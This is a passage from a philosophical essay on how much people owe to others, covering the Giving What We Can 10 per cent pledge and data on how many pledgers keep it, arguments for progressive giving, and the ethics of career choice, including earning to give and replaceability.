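Counting the future also weakens Sobel's defence of consequentialism. Sally can complain that a lenient morality lets her die. But most policies that affect the far future also change who is born, so people in a worse future usually can't complain that we made them worse off, because they wouldn't otherwise have existed. Poor people alive today can complain that consequentialism would have us spend money on the future instead of on them. Mogensen is inclined to think that this makes utilitarianism less plausible overall.

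The exact figure of 97.5 per cent is unreliable because it assumes that investment earns the same return however much people save, and that productivity never grows by itself. Nicholas Stern and other economists object that the best saving rate is much lower if productivity does grow by itself, although people still save up to half of their income in James Mirrlees's more realistic version. The argument about extinction is also incomplete. If everyone alive today spent money on preventing extinction, the best projects would soon be fully funded, and each further dollar would do less. Help from our descendants raises what we owe, but help from our contemporaries may lower it, and Mogensen doesn't work out which effect is larger.

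Hooker's theory faces the same difficulty. Suppose that nearly everyone in every generation accepted a rule to save a third of their income. The gains could go on for as long as there were people to enjoy them, so only a very heavy burden of teaching the rule could keep it out of the best code. Sauchelli thinks Hooker may have overestimated that burden.

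## The 10 per cent pledge

Murphy and Hooker work out what people would owe if nearly everyone helped. Giving What We Can, which Toby Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill helped found in 2009, asks people to give now, even though most others don't. Its members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income, for life, to the organisations that can use it most effectively. This is the best-known pledge in effective altruism, the project of using evidence to find and do what helps others most, and the movement built around it.

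According to Giving What We Can's *A powerful community of effective givers*, 11,588 people in 122 countries have taken the pledge. Another 1,853 have taken a trial pledge of at least 1 per cent for a set period. Pledgers have given $404 million between them. About 1,100 people took the full pledge in 2025, and Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) sets a target of roughly 1,500 for 2026.

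A tenth is familiar from religious tithes. MacAskill told an interviewer that in a sense it is "a totally arbitrary number" (Berg 2023, *Why Ten Percent?*). He thinks it has the advantages of being round, achievable and well above what most people would give anyway.

### How many people keep it

Whitfield (2025) found in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation* that 59 per cent of pledgers recorded a gift in their first year. He estimates from a model that the share falls to 44 per cent a year later, 36 per cent the year after that, and just under 30 per cent after five years, where it levels off. Those who keep recording gifts give a fairly steady average of about $8,500 a year.

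Pledgers don't have to report their gifts, so some may be giving without reporting it. Whitfield surveyed pledgers who had recorded nothing for 2023, and 28 of the 48 who answered said they had given to highly effective charities. But only about one in ten had replied. He then followed up with 50 of those who hadn't, and all six who named a figure said they had given such charities nothing. If those six are typical of the people who didn't reply, only about 40 per cent of pledgers gave to highly effective charities that year.

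Six answers are very few to rely on, and two more people said they had given but didn't say how much. Most of those who replied to the follow-up said they had no income at the time or meant to give later, so they may not have abandoned the pledge. On the other hand, Whitfield counts anyone who recorded any gift, and some of them may have given less than a tenth. Giving What We Can's *2025 Impact evaluation* concludes that pledgers drop out faster than he estimated, though those who stay give more over time.

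These figures matter to the two-level argument that people should adopt rules they will keep. The example of the woman choosing how much to give used an invented 95 per cent chance of her keeping a 10 per cent rule in any year. The pledgers' records suggest that was far too high, even for people keen enough to sign up. With a 30 per cent chance, her average gift would be $1,800 a year instead of $5,700. It doesn't follow that she should choose a lower rate, because pledgers may drift away simply because a lifelong promise is easy to forget, whatever the amount. People stop going to cheap gyms too.

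### What a tenth of an income costs

MacAskill, Mogensen and Ord (2018), in *Giving isn't demanding*, defend a duty of about this size. They call it the very weak principle of sacrifice: most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10 per cent of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. Aloyo (2023), in *Effective altruism, tithing, and a principle of progressive giving*, explains that by "middle-class" they mean the top half of earners, apart from people with unusually high living costs, such as those who need expensive care for a disability. Their argument, as he reports it, goes roughly like this:

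1. Whether a duty is too demanding depends on the cost to the agent and on what is at stake. If the stakes are high enough, morality can ask a great deal.
2. The cost that matters is lost well-being, as opposed to lost autonomy or abandoned projects.
3. Money adds less to well-being the more of it you have. An average American whose income is 10 per cent lower is less happy by about 0.1 points on a ten-point scale.
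4. People feel that giving would cost them much more than this, but their intuitions exaggerate the loss.
5. Giving makes people happier, so donors may get back some of what they lose.
6. The same money does an enormous amount of good for people who are very poor.

They conclude that the demandingness objection has no force at all against their principle.

The donor from the pond cases earns $60,000 after tax. If she gives away $6,000, her welfare, measured by the logarithm of income, falls by about 0.105 units. The money could double the incomes of six people who live on $1,000 each, which would raise their total welfare by 6 × 0.693, or about 4.16 units, some 40 times her loss. If she instead gave $100 each to sixty such people, they would gain 5.72 units, about 54 times her loss. Spending $6,000 a year on bed nets would save roughly one child a year.

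The third step can hold even if extra income never stops adding to happiness. Aloyo cites a 2023 study by Matthew Killingsworth, Daniel Kahneman and Barbara Mellers, which found that happiness keeps rising with income for the happiest 80 per cent of people and levels off only for the least happy fifth, somewhere above $60,000 to $90,000. So most donors should expect to lose some happiness, and it now looks wrong to claim, as a supporter of giving did in a forum post also called *Giving isn't demanding*, that income makes little difference to happiness once people have food, water and shelter. But the older studies that best fit MacAskill and his colleagues' case had already found that each doubling of income adds about the same amount of well-being. If 10 per cent less income lowers well-being by 0.1 points, a doubling raises it by about two-thirds of a point, and the newer result gives no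 reason to think that losing a tenth of income lowers it much.

Aloyo's better objection is that these studies compare people who earn different amounts, whereas a donor has the money and then gives it up. Losing a sum usually feels worse than gaining the same sum feels good. If losses hurt twice as much, her gift would lower her score by 0.2 points instead of 0.1, at least for a while. Aloyo knows of no study that follows people who give away a tenth of their income and accounts for how unusual they are. A donor can avoid part of the problem by giving away her pay rises. If her pay grows by 3 per cent a year faster than prices, she could reach a tenth in about four years without cutting her spending.

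In *Giving without sacrifice*, Mogensen (2014) supports the fourth step with research showing that people predict their own feelings badly. They overestimate how strongly and how long events such as losing a job or winning the lottery will affect them. The fifth step is weaker. MacAskill and his colleagues admit that nobody in one of the studies they quote had to spend money they had already planned to spend on themselves. People who enjoy giving away a small windfall might not enjoy giving away $500 every month.

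None of this settles the second step. Someone who cares about Williams's argument will say that the donor could lose a project she has built her life around and still report being happy. At 10 per cent this rarely matters, because someone with $54,000 can still write novels or visit her husband. The case that a tenth is a small sacrifice for her is strong, even if the figure of 0.1 isn't reliable.

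### A rate that rises with income

Aloyo doubts that giving 10 per cent is a small sacrifice for everyone the principle covers. He imagines a school secretary in New York who takes home $40,000 a year, a little above the American median. A one-bedroom flat there cost about $2,700 a month in 2019, and infant care in the state about $15,000 a year. Together these come to $3,950 a month, but he takes home only $3,333. He couldn't cover them even if he gave nothing, so he must already share a flat or rely on relatives. Giving away $333 a month would be hard for him because he has already made the easy savings, and a little money in the bank may be all that protects him from a ruinous medical bill.

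MacAskill and his colleagues could say that he falls under their exception for high living costs. Aloyo replies that they give only one example of such costs, and that "most" of the top half of earners could mean just over half or nearly all. He adds that people tend to overestimate how much those richer than themselves can spare, so a vague exception lets nearly anyone decide that the duty falls on someone else.

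He also thinks a flat rate is unfair. He compares the secretary with a surgeon who takes home $300,000 and spends $60,000 on basic living costs. After giving away a tenth, she still has $210,000 to spend as she likes. But on the logarithmic assumption, giving 10 per cent is the same loss for both, 0.105 units, so the complaint must rest on something else, most likely fixed costs. If the secretary needs $30,000 for necessities, his spare money falls from $10,000 to $6,000, while the surgeon's falls from $240,000 to $210,000. If we take the logarithm of spare money, these are losses of 0.51 and 0.13, so the secretary loses nearly four times as much as the surgeon.

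Aloyo proposes a rate that rises with what people can spare. His illustrative rates, offered only as guidelines, are nothing on the first $50,000, 10 per cent on the next $25,000, 20 per cent from there to $150,000, and a third of everything above that. The surgeon would give $67,500 and keep $232,500. The donor with $60,000 would owe $1,000 a year instead of $6,000, so she would save a child about every five or six years instead of roughly every year. A progressive scheme can therefore require much less of ordinary earners, but it will do more good than the flat rate only if rich people comply. Aloyo points out that one billionaire who gives $1 billion does as much as 250,000 secretaries who each give $4,000.

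His other two points concern wealth. A woman with $100 billion in property and no income would owe nothing under the very weak principle. That seems clearly wrong, so a minimum of 10 per cent of income needs some supplement. People with the same income can also differ in wealth because of injustice. The average white American has about six times as much wealth as the average black American, mainly because of slavery and later discrimination. Two colleagues on the same salary may therefore face very different risks in giving the same amount, because only one has savings to fall back on if she loses her job.

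This is a good reason to take savings into account. But it applies equally to anyone without savings, whatever the reason they have none, so it doesn't give past injustice a role of its own. To argue that people who benefited from injustice owe more than equally rich people who didn't, one needs a duty to repair wrongs, like the one on Ross's list, as well as a duty of beneficence.

A flat 10 per cent is easier to remember and check than a progressive rate. Aloyo accepts that it might therefore raise more money, but says nobody has tested this. He hopes an online calculator could adjust the progressive rate for rent, childcare and debt. But with more adjustments, people can more easily find one that excuses them, which is the weakness he sees in the exception for high living costs.

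### Why stop at a tenth?

Another complaint is that MacAskill and his colleagues concede the demandingness objection to the stronger duty by showing how small a sacrifice it is to give 10 per cent. They seem to accept that giving wouldn't be required if the sacrifice were large.

Strictly, the very weak principle doesn't imply that a stronger duty is mistaken, because the principle is that people should give "at least" a tenth. Similarly, a doctor who persuades a heavy smoker to give up one pack a day hasn't conceded that the second pack is harmless. Ord, who defends Singer's conclusion, certainly doesn't think the stronger duty is mistaken. But a defence of the very weak principle isn't a defence of maximising consequentialism. If Mulgan's Affluent gives a tenth, the principle doesn't require her to give up her theatre tickets, so it doesn't settle whether she should.

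More seriously, their evidence about happiness also supports much larger gifts. The table applies this evidence to the donor, assuming that a fall of 0.105 in the logarithm of income lowers happiness by 0.1 points. It calculates the recipients' gains for money spread thinly among people who live on $1,000 a year.

| Share given away | Income left | Fall in happiness out of ten | Recipients' gain in units |
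|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | $54,000 | 0.1 | 6 |
| 20 per cent | $48,000 | 0.2 | 12 |
| 50 per cent | $30,000 | 0.7 | 30 |
| 67 per cent | $20,000 | 1.0 | 40 |

The last row covers giving $40,000 a year, which maximising consequentialism requires of her if she needs the remaining $20,000 to keep her job. On this evidence, giving that much would lower her happiness by about one point out of ten. Someone who considers a drop of 0.1 points trivial may not say the same of a full point, but it's hardly the ruined life that critics describe.

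This result could lead someone to accept the larger duty, as Ord does, or to doubt that a happiness score measures everything she would lose. She might have to leave her neighbourhood, put off having children and give up her book, yet still get used to all of it. The doubt is reasonable, but it is weaker at 10 per cent because she would lose so few of these things. The happiness figures are therefore only part of the reason the weak principle is undemanding. Giving a tenth also leaves her life much as it was.

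### What sort of line it is

If 10 per cent marks a duty, then giving 9 per cent is wrong and giving 10 is permissible. Berg finds this odd, because effective altruists insist that people choose the best charities but are relaxed about how much they give. She considers several explanations of this asymmetry and finds them all inadequate.

On one view, effective altruism is an optional project and not an obligation. MacAskill defines it this way, partly so that people with different moral views can join. But in a 2017 survey, over 56 per cent of members said they thought of it more as a duty than as an opportunity. Berg objects that if it were a project like pottery, people could take it up at whatever level suited them, and 10 per cent would have no special standing. Nor, on Berg's argument, would it make sense to tell people who hadn't joined that they were giving to the wrong things. Yet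 Singer has criticised David Geffen, an entertainment mogul who never claimed to be an effective altruist, for giving millions to a New York arts centre.

People who sign the pledge acquire a duty because they have made a promise. This explains what is wrong with quietly stopping, but not why anybody should have promised a tenth. If people already had a vague duty to give a fair amount, the arbitrariness of the number may not matter much, because an exact figure makes it possible to tell whether they have done it. Similarly, a court that orders a father to support his child has to name a sum, and could as easily have named one slightly higher. This argument defends choosing 10 per cent over 9 or 11, but not over 30.

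A *satisficing* consequentialist would say that the donor only has to produce a good enough outcome, and that giving a tenth of her income does this. The American philosopher Ben Bradley published an influential objection to such theories in 2006. Suppose 6 units of good a year is enough. The donor's aunt has left $20,000 to people who live on $1,000 a year. The bank will send the money tonight, and it will do about 20 units of good. The donor can press a button that destroys $14,000 of it. The remaining $6,000 will still do about 6 units of good, so the theory permits her to press the button, although this harms the recipients and helps nobody.

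A satisficer might add that people may fall short of the best outcome only when achieving it would require a sacrifice from them. Pressing the button is then wrong, because the donor sacrifices nothing by leaving it alone. But if the button sends the $14,000 to her own account, leaving it alone does require a sacrifice, and the outcome is still good enough if she presses it, so the amended view permits her to. The rich uncle case raises the same problem, and the remedy for both is a constraint against harming people. Someone who accepts one can say that the donor must give a tenth and must also leave other people's gifts alone. But the limit then applies to her duty of beneficence, and the view no longer holds that only outcomes matter.

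*Scalar* consequentialists, of whom the philosopher Alastair Norcross is the best known, hold that giving 10 per cent is better than giving 5 and worse than giving 20, but that no amount separates right from wrong. On this view, the pledge is a useful point at which to praise people. Whether we should blame the donor for giving 5 per cent depends on what blaming her would achieve.

Whether asking for more than 10 per cent would raise more money is partly an empirical question. If a thousand people on $60,000 a year were asked for 10 per cent and fifty agreed, they would give $300,000 a year between them. An appeal for half their income would need only ten takers to raise as much. Ben Sachs, a philosopher whom Berg discusses, argues that effective altruists should ask for more. He relies mainly on experiments in which people cheated for small payments, but only by a little. He infers that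 people who accept a demanding standard will mostly live up to it, cheating only slightly. Berg answers that people who cheat for ten cents in a single experiment may abandon an expensive lifelong commitment altogether.

The pledge data support Berg on this point. Many of Whitfield's pledgers stop recording gifts entirely rather than slipping from 10 per cent to 9, while those who carry on give about as much as before. The data are less informative about whether a stricter pledge would raise more, since nobody has offered the two pledges to comparable groups. Some evidence supports starting low. In 2025 Giving What We Can found that trial pledgers who went on to take the full pledge were much more likely than other members to keep giving, though they may have been keener to begin with.

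On the scalar view, the arbitrariness of 10 per cent is harmless, but we can't call walking past the drowning child wrong, only much worse than rescuing the child. The donor also has no permission to stop giving. She still has most moral reason to do what the maximiser calls her duty, and a conscientious person may find that just as burdensome. Spencer Case therefore argues that satisficing and scalar consequentialism are no less demanding than the maximising kind.

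### Giving nothing and giving badly

The American hotel owner Leona Helmsley left between $3 billion and $8 billion when she died, most of it to a charitable trust. McMahan recounts in *Doing Good and Doing the Best* that the trust's mission statement put the care of dogs first. If she was free to spend the money on herself, it's hard to see how it could be wrong to spend it on dogs. Yet many people who would let her keep it are appalled that she gave so much away and did so little good for people.

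In 2017 the philosopher Joe Horton (not the Horton who wrote about fair shares) sharpened the puzzle into what he called the all-or-nothing problem. Two children are about to be crushed by a collapsing building. You can save one or both, but either way you will lose your arms. It seems permissible to save neither, because the sacrifice is so great. It seems wrong to save only one, because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. But if both claims are true, someone who isn't going to save both ought to save neither. That would be terrible advice, because following it would leave one more child dead.

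Horton's solution is that only people who are unwilling to make the sacrifice may save neither child. If you are willing to lose your arms, you must save both. So a woman who saves one ought to have saved both, not stayed away. In a 2019 reply, Theron Pummer proposed *conditional permissions* instead. On his view, saving only one child is wrong, but given that you won't save both, you may save one or neither. Both solutions let us criticise the woman for not saving the second child without wishing that she had never gone in. Pummer's has the advantage that the woman's obligations don't depend on her state of mind.

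Pummer had already applied this kind of reasoning to charity in 2016. In one of his examples, one trolley is heading for a single stranger and another for a hundred. You can stop only one of them, and you will lose an arm if you do. You may refuse, but if you stop a trolley, it must be the one heading for the hundred. Pummer concludes that even when people are free not to give, they are often bound to give effectively if they give at all. This conditional duty would explain how Singer can criticise Geffen without saying how much a billionaire must give away.

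The example is persuasive because you have no reason to prefer the one stranger to the hundred, whereas people who choose a charity usually have reasons. Berg imagines a mother whose daughter had cancer and who wants to give to research on childhood cancers. She may agree that children with malaria matter just as much and still feel that cancer research is her cause. Pummer says that someone who cares more about a less effective charity may give to it. Berkey objected in 2020 that this leaves the duty with little force. Anyone devoted to guide dogs or opera could ignore the rankings, and effective altruists want to persuade exactly those people.

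Pummer can avoid this with a stronger principle, that it is wrong to do something much worse when the better act would leave you only slightly worse off and everything else is equal. Berkey answers that this principle also applies to people who haven't decided to give, because keeping the money is often much worse than giving it at a slight loss to themselves. When the donor gives $6,000, she loses about 0.105 units and others gain 4.16 or more. If this counts as a slight loss and a large gain, she does wrong by giving nothing. So the conditional duty can't replace an unconditional one unless it is too weak to guide most donors.

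Berkey is right about small gifts. For large sacrifices, the conditional duty can still hold without a duty to make the sacrifice, since a person may refuse to lose an arm. In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer in effect combines both views. He uses 10 per cent of lifetime income as a rough baseline for what people must give, though he thinks the right figure for many of us is considerably lower or higher.

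Thomas Sinclair, as Berg describes, attacks the idea from the other side. He calls it a "halfhearted" alternative to consequentialism because it assumes that people must do the most good unless the sacrifice is great enough to excuse them. Someone who rejects that assumption might see a gift to her local hospice as an expression of gratitude or loyalty, which she needn't defend by comparing it with bed nets. This is persuasive if the hospice nursed her mother, but much less so if she has no tie to either charity and merely chooses the one whose leaflet she prefers.

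Pummer also suggests that donors can follow their attachments without doing less good if they give more. A donor may support a charity half as effective as the best if she gives it twice as much. With a baseline of $6,000, she would owe it $12,000, which lowers her welfare by 0.22 units instead of 0.105. Berg calls this "big altruism" and sees it as a reasonable compromise, but notes that it quickly becomes impossible. If the donor's favourite theatre does a tenth as much good per dollar as the best charity, she would have to give it $60,000, which is everything she earns. She could do that only by finding a job that paid much more.

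## The graduate choosing a career

A donor who wants to give more than her salary allows can look for a better-paid job, and someone starting out can choose a career for the good it would do. Lange, in *Should You Switch to an Altruistic Career?*, describes a student who is about to finish a PhD in philosophy. A prestigious university has offered her a research post, and she would strongly prefer to become a philosopher. But she could also take a job helping people who are very badly off, where she can see that she would do more good. If those are her only options, maximising consequentialism requires her to give up philosophy. Most people would say she may choose either.

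### What a career adds to the stakes

Working 40 hours a week, 50 weeks a year, for 40 years adds up to 80,000 hours, the figure after which Benjamin Todd and William MacAskill named their careers-advice charity. According to 80,000 Hours' *This is your most important decision*, some of the careers open to a person probably do 10, 100 or even 1,000 times as much good as others, and the approach of human-level AI makes the choice matter even more. The charity's reasoning is that three factors multiply: how serious and neglected a problem is, how much a job lets someone contribute to solving it, and how well the job suits them. Someone who doubles all three therefore does eight times as much good.

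The best evidence for such large differences concerns charities. Experts in global health think the best ones save lives about 100 times as cheaply as the average, while most people guess that they are about 50 per cent better. Careers are harder to compare, because nobody can see how well the graduate would have done in the job she turned down. But even with a tenfold difference, four years in the better job would do as much good as forty in the other.

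If the graduate gave up the career she wanted, she would also lose the work itself and the person she would have become by doing it, which she wouldn't lose by giving away a tenth of her pay. In *The Ethics of Choosing Careers and Jobs*, Cholbi quotes the philosopher Norman Care's remark that "one may be, in important part, one's career".

### Sophie's two offers

A job that helps badly-off people directly may do them less good than another job would. In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference*, MacAskill (2013) imagines Sophie, a graduate with two offers. She could work as a doctor for a charity in a poor country on about $50,000 a year, or follow a career that pays $150,000 on average and give away $100,000 of it. She would live on $50,000 either way. People now call the second plan *earning to give*.

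MacAskill thinks Sophie would do far more good by earning to give. Her donations could pay for two charity workers instead of one. She could also choose the best charities, while a job-seeker has to take what is on offer. This choice matters because the best health programmes in poor countries do about 60 times as much good per dollar as the median one. She could also redirect the money if she learned that another cause mattered more.

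His remaining reason is the *replaceability argument*. If Sophie turns down the charity job, another doctor will take it. Suppose she would save ten lives a week and her replacement would save nine. Then her taking the job would save one extra life a week. Somebody else would take the lucrative job too, but that person probably wouldn't give away two-thirds of the pay, so nearly all the good done by the donations depends on Sophie.

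MacAskill guesses that a typical graduate would do 40 times as much good by earning to give. The table shows how much this depends on his assumptions. One unit is the good done by a year's work at an ordinary charity, and only the first row comes from MacAskill.

| Assumptions | Charity job | Earning to give | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations fund two workers at a charity ten times as effective as Sophie's, and half of what she would do there would happen anyway | 0.5 | 20 | 40 |
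| The same, but she could work at the better charity herself | 5 | 20 | 4 |
| The same again, but nobody would replace her | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| The same again, but she can fund only one worker | 10 | 10 | 1 |

Most of the factor of 40 comes from assuming that Sophie would work for a charity much worse than the one she would fund. MacAskill has a point, because applicants can't simply choose their employer. But someone who could get a job at one of the best charities would lose most of the advantage of earning to give.

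His argument works better for a doctor in a rich country. Gregory Lewis, a former doctor, estimates the figures in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*. Dividing the benefits of medicine among Britain's doctors gives about 70 lives each over a career. But Britain already has about 300 doctors for every 100,000 people, and one more would save only about seven lives. Adjusting for other reasons that richer countries are healthier roughly halves this, though the remaining link between doctors and health isn't statistically significant. After also adjusting for nurses and the fixed number of medical school places, Lewis estimates that an extra doctor saves one or two lives in forty years. In his first year as a doctor he gave about £5,000 to global health charities, which he estimates saved 1.6 lives.

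### Would someone else have done it?

In economists' simple model of replacement, when one more person looks for work in a field, pay falls very slightly, employers create slightly more posts and some other people leave for other work. The number of jobs in the field rises by somewhere between zero and one. 80,000 Hours' *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014) puts the increase near zero for medical schools, below 0.5 for banking, and perhaps between 0.5 and 1 for charities, because people who badly want to work for a charity tend to stay when pay falls. The increase is close to 1 at an organisation such as GiveWell, which has had trouble finding suitable staff. These are informed guesses, since economists have few estimates for particular industries.

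The same model weakens the case for paying other people to do the work. If joining a charity adds three-quarters of a job, funding another post adds only a quarter of a job, because the extra money mostly bids up pay. Suppose Sophie could work for the better charity or fund two posts there. Her work would add 7.5 units of good, and her donation would add 5. She could avoid the problem by paying for bed nets instead of staff, but some work needs skilled people more than money.

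The charity 80,000 Hours admitted in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) that it had sometimes given a misleadingly simple account of the replaceability argument. Employers often leave a skilled post empty, or find that the next candidate is much worse. Whoever would have taken the job may also do good elsewhere. The charity still thought that people overestimate the difference they make if they count only what they do directly. But it apologised because some readers may have turned down useful jobs, believing that taking them would make no difference.

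Jeff Kaufman, Julia Wise's husband, has done both kinds of work. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* describes how he earned about $250,000 a year as a software engineer at Google and gave away half, nearly enough to pay two heads of nonprofits $65,000 each. In 2022 he left to help develop a system that looks for new pandemics in wastewater. The couple now give less and expect to do most of their good through their work.

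### Harmful jobs

Replaceability is most controversial as a defence of harmful work. MacAskill considers an engineer at a petrochemical company who gives away much of her pay. If she had refused the job, someone else would have taken it and the company would have emitted just as much carbon dioxide. So nobody is worse off because she took it, and the people she gives to are better off. MacAskill also cites Oskar Schindler, who ran munitions factories for the Nazis, deliberately ran them badly, and used the money to save 1,200 Jews. MacAskill grants for the sake of argument that George the chemist should refuse to work on weapons, but thinks that many graduates have no deep commitment against the industries they might join.

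A critic in the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *If you want to do the most good* replies that the argument has no limit of its own. It would seem to justify working as a hit man, provided that another killer was available and you gave away the fees. MacAskill rules out such careers partly because a morally sensitive person could hardly bring herself to follow one. The critic answers that people who do terrible things often think well of themselves, citing the drug lord Pablo Escobar, who built houses, health centres and schools. In the comments, the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell suggests considering replaceability only when the work doesn't involve gross violations of people's rights. This fits most people's judgements, but it relies on a constraint, like the one that protects the rich uncle, that a strict maximiser can't accept as a basic principle.

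80,000 Hours now advises against jobs that directly do serious harm, even for the sake of a greater good. A maximiser can accept several of the reasons in its article *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*. Harmful work can damage a person's character and the reputation of her cause, and people tend to overestimate the good they will do, especially when they stand to gain. There is also usually a similar, harmless job that does almost as much good.

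The article considers someone in finance who earns $200,000 and gives $50,000 to very effective charities. It estimates that these gifts do as much good as giving $4 million to randomly chosen Americans, while an average job in finance does perhaps $70,000 worth of harm. Because the good is more than 50 times the harm, the article allows that some controversial jobs of this kind are reasonable, though it rules out fraud.

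Sam Bankman-Fried founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give, and 80,000 Hours used to feature him as an example. FTX collapsed in 2022 with billions of dollars of customers' money missing, and a New York jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. The replaceability argument doesn't excuse him, because there is no reason to think somebody else would otherwise have taken that money.

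Maximising looks more dangerous here. Suppose, using invented odds, that a fraud has a 20 per cent chance of producing $10 billion for charity and an 80 per cent chance of losing $8 billion of customers' money. If a dollar is worth 60 times as much to the charity's recipients as to the customers, the expected gain is equivalent to $120 billion and the expected loss is $6.4 billion. A person who trusted these sums would commit the fraud. But the sums leave out what happens to everyone else once people can't trust an exchange or a charity, and the person doing them has a strong motive to get the odds wrong.

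A maximiser can therefore say that nobody should use a decision procedure that allows fraud, but not that a fraud would be wrong if it had the best outcome. One disastrous founder also doesn't show that ordinary earning to give is harmful, since an engineer on a salary has far less opportunity to ruin other people. 80,000 Hours makes a similar distinction, and is much more worried about people who set out to become extremely rich.

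### Stella and Truman

These arguments are about which career does the most good, and MacAskill says he isn't discussing what anyone is obliged to do. Cholbi argues that nobody is obliged to choose a career on that basis. He calls the opposing position the maximalist view.

Cholbi's main argument compares careers with marriage. Stella adores Truman and asks him to marry her. Her family and their friends are longing for the wedding, but Truman only likes her, and the marriage would devastate him. Even if refusing would devastate far more people, he has no duty to accept. Cholbi explains this by calling marriage an *identity-based choice*, in which people decide who they are and who they will become. Since a career shapes a person at least as much as a marriage does, he thinks people may also choose careers mainly by their own values and tastes, as long as they avoid work that is wrong in itself,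 such as torture.

Cholbi is clearly right about Truman, but there are other explanations of why it is permissible for him to refuse. Marriage normally involves physical intimacy, and Truman's claim over his own body is a strong reason to let him decide. A marriage is also worse for both people if one of them agreed to it for the general good, so a utilitarian has reason to want people to marry for love. Careers are different, because a medicine helps premature babies just as much if the woman who developed it would rather have been a philosopher.

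The stakes in the example are also low, since Stella will be unhappy but won't die. If Truman could save a thousand people from a massacre by marrying her, it would be less obvious that he could refuse just because the marriage would change who he became. We already treat work differently from marriage in emergencies. Governments at war have ordered people into mines and factories, and few of those who accept this would let a government order people to marry. So the analogy supports some freedom to choose a career, but less than Cholbi suggests.

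Cholbi distinguishes a career, such as biochemistry, from a particular job, and he thinks ethics offers more guidance about jobs. Gina, a biochemist, can do laboratory research that she would enjoy and that may lead to treatments for unpleasant but non-fatal diseases. Or she can lobby officials to approve a drug that could prolong the lives of hundreds of premature babies a year. Cholbi thinks she may choose the laboratory, because if she had to take the lobbying job, she would also have to take the next one like it, and the one after that. He adds that several of her classmates could lobby just as well.

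The point about classmates is a weak objection to the maximalist view, because a maximiser already takes replacement into account. If a classmate would do the job equally well, Gina would save no extra babies by taking it, and the theory might well imply that she should choose the laboratory. She faces a conflict only if she would do much better than whoever else would get the job. Cholbi concedes that it might then be reasonable to require her to take it, at least if nobody else could succeed. The argument about repeated offers is more serious, but it resembles the argument about the series of ponds. It supports a limit on how much Gina must give up over her life, and she may not have reached that limit when she takes her first job.

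Instead of the maximalist view, Cholbi proposes that people should do their fair share through their work. As in Murphy's theory, a fair share is what someone would have to do if everyone did their part. People who have been lucky or have more career options owe more, and those whose jobs do little good can make up their share by volunteering or giving. On this view, Lange's graduate could accept the research post and perhaps give a tenth of her salary, as the pledgers do. But Cholbi doesn't say how large a share is, so it is hard to tell whether that would be enough.

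### What she has already built

Lange offers another defence of the graduate. He accepts the philosopher Sarah Buss's argument that nobody has yet justified pursuing a career that helps others very little, and tries to provide a justification. He starts from G. A. Cohen's idea that we have reason to preserve valuable things that already exist, rather than simply replace them with better ones. Someone who has written with the same fountain pen for fifteen years may reasonably keep it when a better model appears. Lange thinks a career also has this kind of value, which grows with the years a person has put into it.

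The arithmetic leaves out the attachment that a person who has spent a decade learning philosophy already has to that work. But Lange admits that he can't say how much weight this attachment carries, and some attachments, such as one to a favourite pen, clearly don't justify letting a stranger die. The defence is also weaker for a student than for an established professor, because the student has built less and would lose less by changing. Lange concludes only that people may change their careers gradually.

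Carbonell (2013), in *What We Know and What We Owe*, thinks that probably nobody has to take the morally best career available, but she argues that knowledge and skill bring obligations. She imagines Jimmy, a nursing aide who wants to quit and play online poker for a living. If expertise creates duties, people like Jimmy may be less free to leave a helping career than they were to avoid it, and the graduate may likewise be freer to refuse the altruistic job now than to leave it in ten years' time.

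### Music or medicine

All these defences depend partly on what a person would lose by taking the more useful career. Pummer (2025), in *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, argues that she may refuse it even if she would lose nothing overall. Suppose you could spend decades as either a musician or a doctor. You would enjoy both equally, but as a doctor you would save many lives and be better off, because medicine pays much better. Pummer thinks you may still choose music.

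Scheffler's prerogative can't explain this, because it multiplies your losses and here you have none. Pummer proposes a separate permission to choose how your own life goes. It applies when the options differ in the valuable things they contain, such as creativity or wealth. The permission is stronger the more the options differ and the more you care about what sets your preferred option apart.

He tests the proposal with two careers that are identical except that you would wear red-tinted glasses in the first and green-tinted glasses in the second, and would save many lives only in the second. The choice affects decades of your life, but you plainly have to wear the green glasses, because your life would lack nothing of value if you did. The same reasoning explains why you can't let a child drown to keep your shoes clean.

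The contrast with the glasses is persuasive, but the example of music and medicine is hard to imagine as Pummer describes it. People who picture a musician becoming a doctor are likely to picture her missing music, even when he tells them that she would be no worse off. Their judgement may then come from a loss that he has asked them to ignore. Someone who does ignore it has to tell the people the doctor would have saved that they must die because two equally good lives would contain different things. Pummer doesn't think that every life must contain some fixed amount of freedom, and he leaves open how strong the permission is. This matters less for Lange's graduate, who strongly prefers philosophy and would give up a good deal of what she wants.

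### Duty or opportunity

80,000 Hours mostly avoids saying that anyone has to take a particular job. It calls a career "your biggest opportunity to make a difference to the world", and tells readers to do something else if earning to give wouldn't motivate them. It no longer thinks earning to give is typically the best path, and recommends it mainly to people who suit a well-paid job and have no equally good way to help directly.

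The charity also suggests that someone who finds a career 100 times as useful could follow it for ten years and then spend thirty doing whatever makes her happiest. She would still have done far more good than in forty years of her original career. A maximiser would have to carry on unless she burned out or became less useful, because ten years at 100 units a year produce 1,000 units and forty produce 4,000.

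How much a graduate would sacrifice depends on how well people can predict which work will satisfy them. In EconTalk's *Making Your 80,000 Hours Count* (2026), Todd argues that "follow your passion" is bad advice and that engaging work, supportive colleagues and meaningful problems matter more. If so, the philosopher might be happier in the other job than she expects. But MacAskill treats burnout as a serious risk for people who take jobs they hate in order to give, though he offers no figures for how common it is. He sensibly suggests trying such a job for a year or two, but a philosopher who leaves academia may not get back in.

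If Todd is right, it is harder to treat the better career as merely an opportunity. 80,000 Hours says that some careers may do 100 times as much good as others while being similarly satisfying. Someone who could switch to one of them would give up little and could save many lives, so even Singer's weak principle would seem to require the switch. She could answer that her present career is a large part of who she is, or rely on Pummer's permission, but she could no longer say that the change would leave her much worse off.

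## The chicken dinner and the vegan dessert

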